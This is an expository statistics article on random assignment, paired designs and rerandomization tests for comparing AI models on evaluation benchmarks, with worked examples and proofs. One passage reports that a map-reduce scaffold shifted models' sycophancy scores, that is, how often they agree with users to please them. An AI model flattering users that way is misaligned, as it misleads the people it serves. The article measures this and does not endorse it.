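# Balanced Random Assignment of Evaluation Items and the Validity of Randomization Tests

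## Why test items are split between conditions

Balanced random assignment divides the units of an experiment between conditions by chance while keeping the groups similar in features the experimenter knows beforehand. A randomization test, the matching method of analysis, compares the observed result with the results that other possible divisions would have given. Jerzy Neyman and Ronald Fisher developed the underlying ideas in the 1920s and 1930s, largely for agricultural field trials. The same ideas apply to artificial intelligence when the units are test questions and the conditions are two versions of a model.

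### Items, arms and outcomes

A safety benchmark might contain 200 harmful requests, half asked outright and half made within a story or role-play. A developer has fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a small set of new examples) and wants to know whether this variant refuses harmful requests more often than the original model, the control. A refusal scores 1 and compliance scores 0.

Each prompt is an item, the unit that goes to one of the conditions. The variant and the control are the two arms. Whether a prompt is outright or disguised is a covariate, a feature of the item that the developer knows before the experiment starts. The assignment, or split, lists which arm each item goes to. One can write it as $Z = (Z_1, \dots, Z_n)$, where $Z_i = 1$ if item $i$ goes to the variant and $Z_i = 0$ if it goes to the control.

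Every item has two potential outcomes: $Y_i(1)$, its score if the variant receives it, and $Y_i(0)$, its score if the control does. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out two assumptions hidden in this notation. An item's outcome must not depend on where the other items go, which is the no-interference assumption. And each arm must be one well-defined thing, so "the variant" cannot mean one system prompt on Monday and another on Tuesday. Given both, the average effect of the fine-tuning is

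$$\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\{Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\}.$$

If each prompt goes to only one model, the developer sees only one of the two outcomes for each item, and so has to estimate $\tau$. The usual estimate is the difference in means, which is the refusal rate in the variant's arm minus the refusal rate in the control's arm.

The sharp null hypothesis is that $Y_i(1) = Y_i(0)$ for every item. This strong assumption is useful because it fills in all the missing outcomes. Suppose the developer runs a pilot with eight prompts, giving four to each model at random. The variant refuses all four of its prompts and the control refuses one, a difference in means of 0.75. Under the sharp null, either model would have refused the same five prompts, so only the split is a matter of chance. There are 70 ways to choose four prompts out of eight. Five of them give the variant four of the five refused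 prompts, which produces the largest possible difference. The p-value, the probability under the null of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, is therefore 5/70, or about 0.07. With 100 items split evenly there are more than $10^{29}$ splits, so in practice analysts draw a few thousand of them at random. Such a test rejects a true sharp null no more often than its stated level, provided that each split is weighted by its probability under the actual assignment procedure.

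Language models usually sample their answers, so the same model may refuse a prompt on one run and comply on the next. The sharp null is then that both models respond to each prompt with the same probabilities. The reasoning still applies, because we can imagine that the answers were fixed before anyone assigned the prompts to models.

### Running every item under both conditions

Before splitting test items between conditions, the developer should check whether a split is needed. In most fields it is, because only one potential outcome can be observed for each unit. *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives the example of a person whose headache persists without aspirin and later disappears after taking it. The person before and the person after count as two units, each with an outcome missing, since the headache might have gone away by itself. With a prompt, however, the developer can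 observe both outcomes by sending it to both models in separate sessions, because neither run changes the prompt. As Wang noted in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), models can produce independent answers to the same question, while humans cannot completely forget what they thought the first time.

Running every item in both arms is a paired design, or a crossed design when there are more than two conditions. Its advantage shows up in a simple model of a score. Let the score of model $m$ on item $i$ be

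$$s_{i,m} = \mu + \alpha_m + \delta_i + \gamma_{i,m},$$

where $\mu$ is an overall average, $\alpha_m$ is the model's own contribution, $\delta_i$ is how easy the item is for everyone, and $\gamma_{i,m}$ is whatever remains. Subtract one model's score from the other's on the same item and $\delta_i$ cancels. What does not cancel is difficulty peculiar to one model, along with the randomness of its sampling, because both of those sit in $\gamma_{i,m}$.

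The formulas that evaluators now use for this come from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, written when most reports of benchmark scores gave no error bars. Miller treats the questions as random draws from a larger unseen pool. If $d_i$ is the score difference on question $i$ and $\bar{d}$ is the average difference, the paired standard error is

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \bar{d})^2}.$$

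The unpaired standard error of the difference, $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$, doesn't account for both models answering the same questions. The paired variance is smaller by $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_A, x_B)/n$, where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the two models' expected scores on a question, so pairing helps to the extent that the same questions are hard for both models. If each model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the correlation between them is 0.5, each variance is 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so pairing halves the variance of the difference.

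Suppose that on the safety benchmark, both models refuse 132 of the 200 prompts, the variant alone refuses another 24, the control alone refuses another 8, and neither refuses the remaining 36. The variant's refusal rate is then 78% and the control's is 70%. The table shows the standard error of that 8-point difference under four ways of allocating model runs, assuming the same refusal rates each time.

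| Design and analysis | Model runs | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 prompts to both models, paired | 400 | 2.8 | 2.6 to 13.4 |
| All 200 prompts to both models, pairing ignored | 400 | 4.4 | −0.6 to 16.6 |
| 100 prompts to both models, paired | 200 | 3.9 | 0.3 to 15.7 |
| 100 prompts to each model, no overlap | 200 | 6.2 | −4.2 to 20.2 |

Splitting the prompts between conditions more than doubles the standard error compared with running every prompt under both conditions. With a split, the developer would need about 1,000 prompts to bring the standard error back down to 2.8 points.

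Pairing does not remove the randomness in the models' answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the difference between two models with about 50% accuracy has a standard error of 6 percentage points unpaired and 4 paired. Averaging many answers per question as well as pairing reduces it to 1 or 2 points. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, in paired comparisons, the noise from sampling answers usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. An evaluator who has already paired the items will therefore often gain more from repeated runs than from new questions.

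Related questions need another correction. A reading-comprehension test may ask ten questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong. Miller's clustered formula adds up the products of the deviations within each group $c$ of related questions:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_c \sum_i \sum_j (d_{i,c} - \bar{d})(d_{j,c} - \bar{d})\Big)^{1/2}.$$

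If the deviations within a group are unrelated, the cross terms roughly cancel and the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary paired one. If they are strongly correlated, the group counts as little more than one observation. For single-model scores on the reading test DROP, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the one that ignores clustering. Even without clusters, detecting a 3-point difference four times out of five takes about 969 independent questions in Miller's worked example, which assumes that the score differences have a variance of 1/9.

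### Crossed evaluations in 2026

Miller's formulas compare two models, but developers often compare many. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, fits the additive score model above to any number of models at once. For two models, the resulting test is the same as the paired one. The extension was tested on six small open models, with accuracies between 24% and 29%, that all answered the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. A first attempt accounted for differences in difficulty between subjects but not between individual questions. The standard error of a comparison was 1.57 points, about the same as when the pairing is ignored. Adding a term for each question lowered it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 of a direct paired test. Matching on subject alone therefore provides almost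 none of the precision gained by matching individual questions.

Pairing does not prevent the false positives that arise from making many comparisons. In the same data, five of the 15 pairs formed by the six models differed significantly in a paired test at the 5% level, and three remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In a simulation with four equally good models, Mandujano Reyes found at least one false difference in 19% of runs without correction for the six comparisons.

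*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of test. The benchmark has 136 tasks in which an AI agent has to turn application code into a running, monitored system, and seven models attempted every task once. The tasks fall into 14 families that share structure, so the unit of analysis is the family. To compare two models, the test takes the difference on each task (1, 0 or −1), adds up the differences within each family, and then flips the sign of whole families in all $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ possible combinations. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average difference is at least as large, in either direction, as the real one. Gemini-3.6-Flash resolved 75.0% of the tasks and the smaller Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite resolved 52.9%. Only 24 combinations gave a difference at least as large, for an exact p-value of 0.0015. When Gemini-3.6-Flash was compared with Claude-Sonnet-5,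 which resolved 72.8%, 9,728 combinations did so, for a p-value of 0.59, so the test does not distinguish the top two models on the leaderboard.

This kind of sign-flipping is now common practice. The software library that Chandrahas described in *evalci* (2026) flips the sign of each item's difference, and tries every pattern of flips when there are 12 items or fewer. For the safety benchmark, only the 32 prompts on which the models disagree matter. If each disagreement were a coin toss, a split as uneven as 24 to 8 would occur with probability 0.007. In a reanalysis of nine models on the MMLU benchmark, Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test because the published source gave only total scores. All nine models may well have answered the same questions, but their results can't be paired without item-level records.

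FDE-Bench involved no physical randomization. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, reserve that name for tests based on physical randomization and call the others quasi-randomization tests. Both kinds can use the same arithmetic, such as flipping signs within pairs. This reproduces the experimenter's procedure if the experimenter randomized which member of each pair got the treatment. If an analyst only formed the pairs afterwards, the test has to assume that the two members are interchangeable. Ding and colleagues state such an assumption: under the null, the two models' labels are interchangeable within each family. That is reasonable if the runs took place under equal conditions. It would be less reasonable if one model's runs had fallen mostly on a busy machine, and Ding and colleagues do report that some timed checks failed on a loaded host and passed on an idle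 one. So even in a fully crossed evaluation, it is worth randomizing the order of the runs and their assignment to machines.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) has the largest of these crossed designs. It tests whether safety scores change when a model works inside a scaffold, the surrounding program that breaks up tasks or adds a critic. Each of six models was tested on 2,617 cases in four configurations, for a total of 62,808 records. Map-reduce, a scaffold that hands pieces of each question to separate model calls, lowered the pooled safety score by 7.3 points compared with direct calls (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). Two other scaffolds lowered it by 0.8 points each. Because each model ran the same cases with and without the scaffold, differences in question difficulty cannot explain the drop. They also cannot explain why, on the same items testing for sycophancy (agreeing with users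 to please them), map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

Gringras analysed 60,112 of the records, so the crossing was not quite complete. Most of those excluded were 2,000 sycophancy records attributed to Gemini 3 Pro but produced by a different Gemini model. They were missing from all four configurations, so comparisons between scaffolds within Gemini still rest on much the same items. Comparisons between models are less reliable. Gemini's pooled score on direct calls is 89.6% and that of Opus 4.6 is 85.2%, but these scores don't show which model is safer, because Gemini's average leaves out by far the hardest of the four benchmarks, on which models gave a non-sycophantic answer only about a third of the time.

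### When an item can be used only once

Sometimes an item's outcome under the second condition can't be observed, most clearly when a person does the work. Ding and colleagues had one engineer, directing Claude-Sonnet-5, attempt 25 of the FDE-Bench tasks. The engineer resolved 23, while the model working alone resolved 18. Repeating the 25 tasks with another assistant wouldn't show how the same engineer would have done with it originally, because the engineer would already know the answers. Studies of AI assistance therefore divide tasks between conditions, as the research organisation METR did when it randomly allowed or forbade AI on software developers' real tasks.

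Live users pose a similar problem. A company can replay a logged prompt through a second model, but it cannot observe how the user would have reacted to the second reply. The reply a user sees affects what they type next, whether they come back the next day and whether they report a bad answer. A study of these outcomes has to assign each user, or at least each request, to one arm.

Exposure can also alter the item. FDE-Bench avoids one form of this by rebuilding every submission on a clean copy of the task, so that one agent's repairs do not help the next. A live production system has no clean copy, so once one agent has fixed a fault, the other can no longer find it. A task also loses its value as a test once models have trained on it. FDE-Bench releases what the agent sees in every task but withholds the grading checks and solutions for most of them. Its protocol also replaces those tasks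 in waves and rules out comparing results across waves.

Cost is the most common reason for splitting items between conditions, but also the weakest. If the budget covers 200 runs, the developer in the safety example can send 200 prompts to one model each or 100 prompts to both. In the table above, the second plan has the smaller standard error, 3.9 points against 6.2, and it will have the smaller error whenever the same prompts tend to be hard for both models. Cost forces a split only when every item must be handled and the developer cannot pay to run any of them twice. For example, a firm that needs all 200 of its support tickets answered cannot leave half of them unanswered to get a more precise comparison.

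### How an uneven split imitates a model difference

When test items must be split between conditions, judgement is a poor way to decide where each item goes. *A First Course in Causal Inference* simulates a treatment that harms patients slightly on average, with an effect close to −0.5. The difference in means is +2.17 when a doctor who knows each patient's effect treats only those who will not be harmed, and −0.55 when the doctor flips a coin. Similarly, an engineer who sends a variant the prompts it seems best suited to would make it look better than it is.

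Random assignment has no such bias, but a particular draw can still give one arm more easy items than the other. Wang compares this to giving two models different exams. If one model scores 50% on this year's paper and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. When items are either easy or hard, the false difference in scores equals the difference between the arms in their share of easy items, multiplied by the difference in success rate between easy and hard items.

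Suppose the fine-tuning had no effect, and both models refuse 90 of the 100 outright requests and 50 of the 100 disguised ones. If a random split gives the variant 57 outright requests and 43 disguised ones, and the control the reverse, the variant's expected refusal rate is 72.8% and the control's is 67.2%. The variant appears 5.6 percentage points safer only because it received more of the outright requests. About one random split in fifteen is at least this imbalanced, in one direction or the other.

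Results from FDE-Bench suggest that real tasks can be just as uneven. Agents either build a deployment from nothing (66 tasks) or repair a broken one (70 tasks), and repair is far easier for all seven models. Gemini-3.6-Flash resolved 87.1% of the repair tasks and 62.1% of the build tasks. If two identical copies of this model each received 68 tasks, and a random split gave 40 repair tasks to one and 30 to the other, their expected scores would differ by 3.7 points, more than the 2.2 points between first and second place on the leaderboard. About one random split in eight is at least this uneven. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which resolved 88.6% of repair tasks and 42.4% of build tasks, the same split would produce a gap of 6.8 points.

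None of this makes a randomization test invalid, because its reference distribution includes lopsided splits. Over many draws, the errors from those splits average out to zero. But they widen the distribution, which makes real effects harder to detect, and they put an evaluator in an awkward position if she notices after the draw that one arm got the easy prompts. In the safety example, if the fine-tuning did nothing, the difference in means would vary from split to split with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. Allowing only splits that give each arm 50 prompts of each kind would lower that to 5.9. The improvement is modest because most of the variation in difficulty is among prompts of the same kind. Removing more of it would require covariates that predict refusals better than whether a request is outright or disguised.

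## Six prompts and two draws: a test when splits are not equally likely

A developer splitting prompts between two models can make the two groups of prompts more alike by drawing several random splits and keeping the most balanced one. The chosen split is still random, but some splits are more likely than others. A randomization test that ignores this can reject a true null hypothesis more often than its stated level. Six prompts are few enough to work out every probability by hand.

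### Keeping the better of two draws

Suppose the six prompts have difficulties 1 to 6, and three go to each arm. There are 20 possible splits. The developer measures a split's imbalance by the difference between the two arms' difficulty sums. The notation {1,3,6} means that the variant gets prompts 1, 3 and 6. That split has sums of 10 and 11, so its imbalance is 1. The split {4,5,6} has sums of 15 and 6, so its imbalance is 9.

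The developer draws two splits independently, each from all 20 with equal probability, and keeps the one with the smaller difference. If they tie, she tosses a coin. There are 400 equally likely pairs of draws. In one of them, both draws are {1,3,6}. In another 28, one draw is {1,3,6} and the other is one of the 14 splits with a larger difference, so she keeps {1,3,6}. In another 10, the other draw is one of the five remaining splits with a difference of 1, so she keeps {1,3,6} half the time. The probability of {1,3,6} is therefore (1 + 28 + 5)/400, or 0.085. In general, a split that is one of $b$ equally balanced splits and has a smaller difference than $w$ others has probability $(b + 2w)/400$.

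| Difference in difficulty sums | Number of splits | Example | Probability of each, single draw | Probability of each, better of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | {1,3,6} | 0.05 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 6 | {1,2,6} | 0.05 | 0.055 |
| 5 | 4 | {1,2,5} | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 2 | {3,5,6} | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 9 | 2 | {4,5,6} | 0.05 | 0.005 |

One extra draw improves balance, reducing the average squared difference from 21 to about 8.8. But it also makes the most balanced splits 17 times as likely as the least balanced ones.

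### The same failures, two p-values

Suppose the fine-tuning had no effect, and prompts 1, 3 and 6 fail whichever model answers them. The test statistic is the number of failures in the variant's arm. If the split is {1,3,6}, the variant gets all three failures and the control gets none. Only one of the 20 possible splits gives this result, so a test that treats them as equally likely has p = 1/20 = 0.05 and rejects at the 5% level. But the developer's procedure produces {1,3,6} 8.5% of the time, so the correct p-value is 0.085, and the test wrongly rejects in 8.5% of such experiments.

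If only prompts 4, 5 and 6 fail, the error is in the opposite direction. The same test rejects only when the split is {4,5,6}, which happens 0.5% of the time, so the correct p-value is 0.005.

The second case is closer to what a developer should expect, because hard prompts usually fail more often. Similarly, Morgan and Rubin (2012), who gave rerandomization its first formal treatment, noted that balancing covariates that predict the outcome makes the estimate more precise, so a conventional analysis that ignores the balancing is too cautious. The test rejects too often when the failures are spread evenly over the difficulty scale, as with prompts 1, 3 and 6. If difficulty is unrelated to failure, so that every set of three prompts is equally likely to be the failing one, the errors cancel and the average rejection rate is exactly 5%.

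The p-value of 0.005 is correct but a little hard to accept, because anyone can see before the models answer that {4,5,6} is lopsided in difficulty, which is an obvious explanation for the variant's three failures. The test's guarantee holds for the whole procedure over repeated draws, not for each split separately. A developer who wants a stronger guarantee can compare the actual split only with splits that have the same absolute difference in difficulty. Zhang and Zhao prove that such a conditional test is valid as long as the analyst groups the splits without looking at the outcomes. The six-prompt splits within each group are equally likely. Since {4,5,6} shares its group only with {1,2,3}, its p-value becomes 1/2. For {1,3,6}, the p-value becomes 1/6.

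### Why the matching distribution gives a valid test

The general result needs no balance and no equal probabilities. Let $\pi(z)$ be the probability that the procedure actually used produces split $z$, and let $y$ be the list of outcomes. Under the sharp null, $y$ is the same for every split. Let $T(z, y)$ be any statistic for which larger values count as stronger evidence against the null. The p-value for split $z$ is

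$$p(z) = \sum_{z'} \pi(z')\,\mathbf{1}\{T(z', y) \ge T(z, y)\},$$

which is the probability that the procedure would produce a statistic at least as large as the one observed. The claim is that if $Z$ is drawn from $\pi$ and the sharp null is true, then $P\{p(Z) \le \alpha\} \le \alpha$ for every level $\alpha$.

To prove it, let $R$ be the set of splits with $p(z) \le \alpha$, so that the test rejects exactly when $Z$ falls in $R$. If $R$ is empty, the test never rejects. Otherwise, let $z^*$ be a split in $R$ with the smallest statistic. Then $R$ lies inside the set of splits $z'$ with $T(z', y) \ge T(z^*, y)$. The probability of that set is $p(z^*)$ by definition, and $p(z^*) \le \alpha$ because $z^*$ belongs to $R$. So the probability of $R$ is at most $\alpha$.

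The argument holds for any number of items and any statistic, including one that adjusts for difficulty. The choice of statistic affects only how often the test detects a real effect. With very few items, a valid test can be very conservative. In the example, when prompts 1, 3 and 6 fail, the smallest possible p-value is 0.085, so the correct test never rejects at the 5% level.

Zhang and Zhao prove the theorem for any known assignment distribution. Branson and Bind (2017), in *Randomization-based Inference for Bernoulli-Trial Experiments and Implications for Observational Studies*, prove it for experiments in which a separate biased coin assigns each unit. Their example has ten units whose probabilities of treatment range from 0.1 to 0.9. Excluding the two splits that put every unit in one arm leaves 1,022 splits, of which 164 give a difference in means at least as large as the observed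 1.06. Counting the splits equally gives p = 0.16, while weighting each by its probability gives p = 0.12.

### How much a mismatch can cost

The proof uses $\pi$ in two places, as the weights in the p-value and as the distribution that produces the actual split. Suppose the analyst uses some other distribution $Q$ for the weights. The proof then shows only that $Q(R) \le \alpha$, where $R$ is again the set of splits that the test rejects. The real rejection rate is $\pi(R)$. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set:

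$$d_{TV}(\pi, Q) = \max_A |\pi(A) - Q(A)| = \frac{1}{2}\sum_z |\pi(z) - Q(z)|.$$

It follows that

$$\pi(R) \le Q(R) + d_{TV}(\pi, Q) \le \alpha + d_{TV}(\pi, Q).$$

In the six-prompt example, the better-of-two procedure and the equal-probability test differ most in the probability they give to the set of 12 splits whose difficulty sums differ by 1 or 3. That probability is 0.84 under the procedure and 0.60 under the test, so the distance is 0.24. A 5% test therefore falsely rejects at most 29% of the time.

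That is far above the 8.5% found earlier. A 5% test can reject at most one of the 20 splits, and no split has a probability above 0.085, so 8.5% is the highest rate that any statistic and any pattern of failures can produce. Reaching the full excess of 0.24 would take a test at the 60% level that rejected exactly the 12 balanced splits, using a statistic that measured balance and ignored the models' answers. With the number of failures as the statistic, the excess is at most 0.095 at any level.

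*The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (2018) contains a bound of the same form, for tests of whether two variables are independent given a third. It also proves that some statistic and some level reach the bound for one such test with many simulated copies of the data. Common statistics such as a correlation should be less sensitive. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) helps to explain why. Its test shuffles one variable among observations with similar values of the third. The excess error is bounded by a sum of products of two factors, one measuring how much the first variable's distribution changes among the shuffled observations and the other measuring the same for the second variable. If either factor is zero, there is no excess error. Similarly, in the six-prompt example, the wrong reference distribution does no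 harm on average when difficulty and failure are unrelated.

For a procedure that keeps the best of several draws, there is a simpler and often tighter bound. The chosen split is one of the $k$ splits drawn, so it can fall in $R$ only if at least one of those draws does. If the test treats splits as equally likely, each draw lands in $R$ with probability at most $\alpha$, and therefore

$$\pi(R) \le 1 - (1 - \alpha)^k.$$

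For a 5% test, this bound is 9.75% with two draws and 40% with ten. With a thousand draws it is practically 100%, so it offers no protection. The error will seldom be that large, because a difference in outcomes is not a measure of balance. But the developer doesn't need to rely on that, because she can use the right distribution.

Zhang and Zhao's reanalysis of an Australian hospital trial illustrates how results can change when a test shuffles something that was not randomized. Six wards stopped their weekend health services one at a time in random order, and the outcome was patients' length of stay. Only the order was randomized, so a valid randomization test compares the observed result with those under the 720 possible orders. With a simple difference in average (log) stay, this test gives p = 0.083. Shuffling the ward or the month recorded for each patient, neither of which was randomized,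 gives p-values that round to zero. The corresponding 90% intervals for the effect are 0.30 to 0.42 when wards are shuffled and 0.13 to 0.24 when months are shuffled, so they do not overlap. Using a statistic that adjusts for differences between wards lowers the valid test's p-value to 0.004, which is strong evidence of an effect and does not require changing the reference distribution.

### Rerunning the draw

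Few developers could derive a table of probabilities for 200 prompts and five covariates, and they do not need one. They can rerun the whole procedure on a computer. In the example, one rerun draws two fresh splits, keeps the better one, tosses a coin for ties, and counts how many of the recorded failures would have fallen in the variant's arm. After $B$ reruns, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{reruns with a statistic at least as large as the observed one}\}}{B + 1}.$$

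More likely splits come up more often in the reruns, so they don't need to be weighted separately. If prompts 1, 3 and 6 fail and the split is {1,3,6}, about 850 of 9,999 reruns will reproduce that split, and $\hat{p}$ will be close to 0.085, with a simulation error of about 0.003.

The p-value $\hat{p}$ is valid for any number of reruns. Under the sharp null, the actual split and the $B$ simulated ones are $B + 1$ independent draws from the same distribution, applied to the same outcomes, so the actual split's statistic is equally likely to have any rank among the $B + 1$ statistics. The p-value is at most $\alpha$ only if that statistic is among the top $\alpha(B + 1)$, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$. Ties can only make the p-value larger. More reruns make the result more stable and allow smaller p-values, since the smallest possible value is $1/(B + 1)$.

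The added 1s stand for the actual split. Many analysts leave them out and divide the count by $B$, treating the p-value as a quantity to estimate. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, calculate that with a continuous statistic the test then rejects a true null with probability $(\lfloor B\alpha \rfloor + 1)/(B + 1)$, where the brackets mean rounding down. At the 5% level this is 9.5% with 20 reruns and 5.1% with 1,000. An extra tenth of a percentage point rarely matters for one test, but it matters for thousands. If a laboratory tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each and none has any effect, about 30 will get a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple testing can remove them. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the proof of validity fails without the added 1s, because a p-value of zero could then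 occur under the null.

Every simulated split has to come from the original procedure, started afresh. Rearranging the split that was used, even in ways that look balanced, can make the test invalid. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (Ramdas, Barber and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. Four independent scores come from the same normal distribution, and the statistic is the sum of the first two. The analyst compares the data with two rearrangements, one that swaps score 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, and one that swaps 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. Both exchange the first pair of scores with the second. When the first pair has the larger sum, which happens half the time, neither rearrangement gives as large a sum and the p-value is 1/3. A test at the 1/3 level therefore rejects a true null half the time. The paper's correction draws one rearrangement at random from the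 list, which also includes leaving the data alone, and undoes it before applying the others. The p-value is then 1/3 only one time in six.

Another shortcut is to draw splits uniformly and weight each by its probability under the real procedure. Branson and Bind tried this in simulations with 100 units, where drawing directly from the distribution they wanted was slow. With 1,000 weighted draws, the test rejected a true null substantially more than 5% of the time. The excess shrank as they raised the number of draws to 5,000 and then 25,000.

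### Best of ten, best of a thousand

Keeping the best of a fixed number of draws is a common design outside AI. Bruhn and McKenzie (2009, *In Pursuit of Balance*) surveyed researchers who run field experiments in developing countries and found that some did this, while others redrew until the split met a balance threshold. Wang and Li (2023, *Asymptotic Theory of the Best-Choice Rerandomization using the Mahalanobis Distance*) list 13 more recent studies that explicitly kept the best of several draws, in fields from the social sciences to biomedicine. One advantage of this design is that it always ends, whereas a threshold can be so strict that no split meets it.

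Wang and Li study the version that measures imbalance by the Mahalanobis distance, which combines the differences in several covariate means into one number. In large experiments, they find that keeping the best of $k$ draws lowers the variance of the difference in mean outcomes by a fraction

$$(1 - v)\,R^2,$$

where $R^2$ is the share of that variance that the covariates explain and $v$ is the share of covariate imbalance that survives the selection. With two covariates, $v$ works out to exactly $1/k$. If the covariates explain half the variance, keeping the better of two draws lowers it by 25%, the best of ten by 45%, and the best of a thousand by just under 50%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the first few draws, although it comes more slowly when there are more covariates to balance.

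Extra draws also make the assignment less random. In the six-prompt example with ten draws, the six most balanced splits have a combined probability of 97%, and {1,3,6} alone has 16.2%. With unlimited draws, each of the six has probability 1/6, so no p-value can be smaller than that. The problem is worse with continuous covariates, because usually only one split, together with its mirror image if the arms are of equal size, has the smallest imbalance. A test that compares only those two splits can't give a p-value below 1/2. Ribeiro Junior and Branson (2025) note in *Does Rerandomization Help Beyond Covariate Adjustment?* that inference based on randomization becomes impossible once only one acceptable split remains. Wang and Li cite earlier advice to use fewer draws than there are units in the experiment. That would allow up to 199 draws for a benchmark of 200 prompts, but the figures above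 suggest that with a few covariates, far fewer draws give most of the benefit.

### Redrawing that nobody recorded

The number of draws affects the p-value as well as the balance. If prompts 1, 3 and 6 fail and the split is {1,3,6}, the correct p-value is 0.05 after one draw, 0.085 for the better of two, 0.11 for the best of three, and 0.167 in the limit. If prompts 4, 5 and 6 fail and the split is {4,5,6}, the p-values for one, two and three draws are 0.05, 0.005 and 0.0005. A developer who remembers only that she "redrew a few times" cannot tell which p-value is correct. The problem is worse if she redrew whenever a split looked wrong, because to calculate the p-value she would have to know how she would have reacted to splits she never saw.

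Morgan and Rubin therefore accept any randomization scheme that the analyst can replicate when running the test. The scheme can be elaborate, and its acceptance criterion can even loosen after each failed draw, as long as the experimenter sets the rule beforehand. Every criticism of rerandomization they knew of concerned redrawing without such a rule, except the complaint that conventional formulas no longer apply. Poor records are a problem in practice. Bruhn and McKenzie found that many papers did not describe their randomization in detail.

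A usable record states how many splits the developer drew, how she measured imbalance and how she broke ties. The easiest way to record this is to keep the code and the random seed, the short number from which a computer generates its random draws. *fastrerandomize* (Goldstein, Jerzak and colleagues, 2025) describes software that already stores splits this way to save memory. The software keeps a key of about two numbers for each split and regenerates the full list when needed. In an experiment with 1,000 units, this takes about one five-hundredth of the space needed to store the full lists.

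If the record is missing, the conditional test described earlier can sometimes still be used. Suppose the developer drew every split uniformly and based her choice only on the difference in difficulty sums. Then splits with the same difference are equally likely, however many times she redrew, and comparing the actual split with those alone gives a valid test. This leaves a small reference set, as it did for the p-values of 1/6 and 1/2 above. The test is no longer valid if she also rejected a split because two similar prompts had landed together. None of this works if she kept redrawing after seeing the models' answers, because the split then depends on the outcomes.

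### Models that sample their answers

The proof treated the outcomes as fixed. For models that sample their answers, the sharp null is only that each prompt's output distribution is the same under both models, and the test remains valid if the runs are also independent of one another.

Under these conditions, any list of outcomes $y$ has the same probability for every split, so the split still has its original distribution $\pi$ once $y$ is known. The proof above therefore applies with $y$ fixed, which gives $P\{p(Z) \le \alpha \mid Y = y\} \le \alpha$. Averaging over all possible lists gives $P\{p(Z) \le \alpha\} \le \alpha$. Zhang and Zhao also hold the potential outcomes fixed first and then average over them. The developer doesn't have to set the model's sampling temperature to zero or know how often each prompt fails. A variant that fails more on some prompts and less on others violates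 this null even if its average failure rate is unchanged.

Independence between runs matters as much as equal failure rates. Suppose each arm runs its three prompts on its own server, each server independently has a 20% chance of crashing, and a prompt fails if and only if its server crashes. Each prompt then has a 20% chance of failing under either model. But there is a 16% chance that only the variant's server crashes, in which case the variant's three prompts fail and the other three pass, whatever the split. The p-value is the probability of that split, which is never above 0.085. A test at the 10% level would therefore reject 16% of the time, even with the correct assignment distribution. Running each prompt in a separate session, on a machine chosen at random for that prompt, prevents a single fault from hitting one whole arm.

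## Redrawing until a balance threshold is met

A developer who wants balanced arms can set a limit on imbalance in advance and redraw until a split meets it. Every split that passes is then equally likely, which is not true when she keeps the best of several draws. The idea is much older than Morgan and Rubin's formal treatment of it. Rubin once asked his adviser, William Cochran, what to do about a badly unbalanced draw. Cochran had put the same question to Fisher, who replied that "if the experiment had not been started, I would rerandomize."

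### The procedure on a 600-prompt benchmark

Suppose a benchmark has 600 prompts, 100 in each of six categories. A contractor works through each prompt with a model's help, and the outcome is whether the session fails. The contractor would remember the answer on a second attempt, so 300 prompts go to the variant and the other 300 to the control. Morgan and Rubin's procedure has six steps:

1. Record the covariates of every prompt. Here they are its category, a difficulty score and the logarithm of its length. Five yes-or-no indicators cover the six categories, because a prompt in none of the five must be in the sixth. That makes seven covariates in all.
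2. Fix a rule that says which splits are acceptable.
3. Draw 300 of the 600 prompts at random for the variant.
4. Check the split against the rule. If it fails, return to step 3.
5. Run the experiment with the first split that passes.
6. Analyse the results with a randomization test, using only simulated splits that pass the same rule.

The usual rule puts a limit on the Mahalanobis distance. Let $d$ be the list of seven differences between the arms' covariate means, and let $S$ be the covariance matrix of the covariates over all $n$ prompts. With arms of equal size, the distance is

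$$M = \frac{n}{4}\, d^{\top} S^{-1} d.$$

With a single covariate, $M$ is the squared ratio of the difference in means to its standard error under a plain random draw. With several, the matrix $S^{-1}$ puts them on a common scale and avoids counting the same imbalance twice when covariates are correlated, as they are if harder prompts tend to be longer. $M$ doesn't depend on which category the developer leaves out or which units she uses for length.

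She accepts a split if $M \le a$, where $a$ is the threshold. The acceptance probability $p_a$ is the chance that a plain random draw passes. In a large experiment, $M$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are covariates, so its average here is 7. To accept one draw in a thousand, she sets $a$ to 0.60. She uses the chi-square approximation only to choose the threshold, so if it is slightly wrong, she will accept a few more or fewer draws than planned, but the test remains valid. In a small experiment, she can simulate many plain draws and choose the threshold from their values of $M$.

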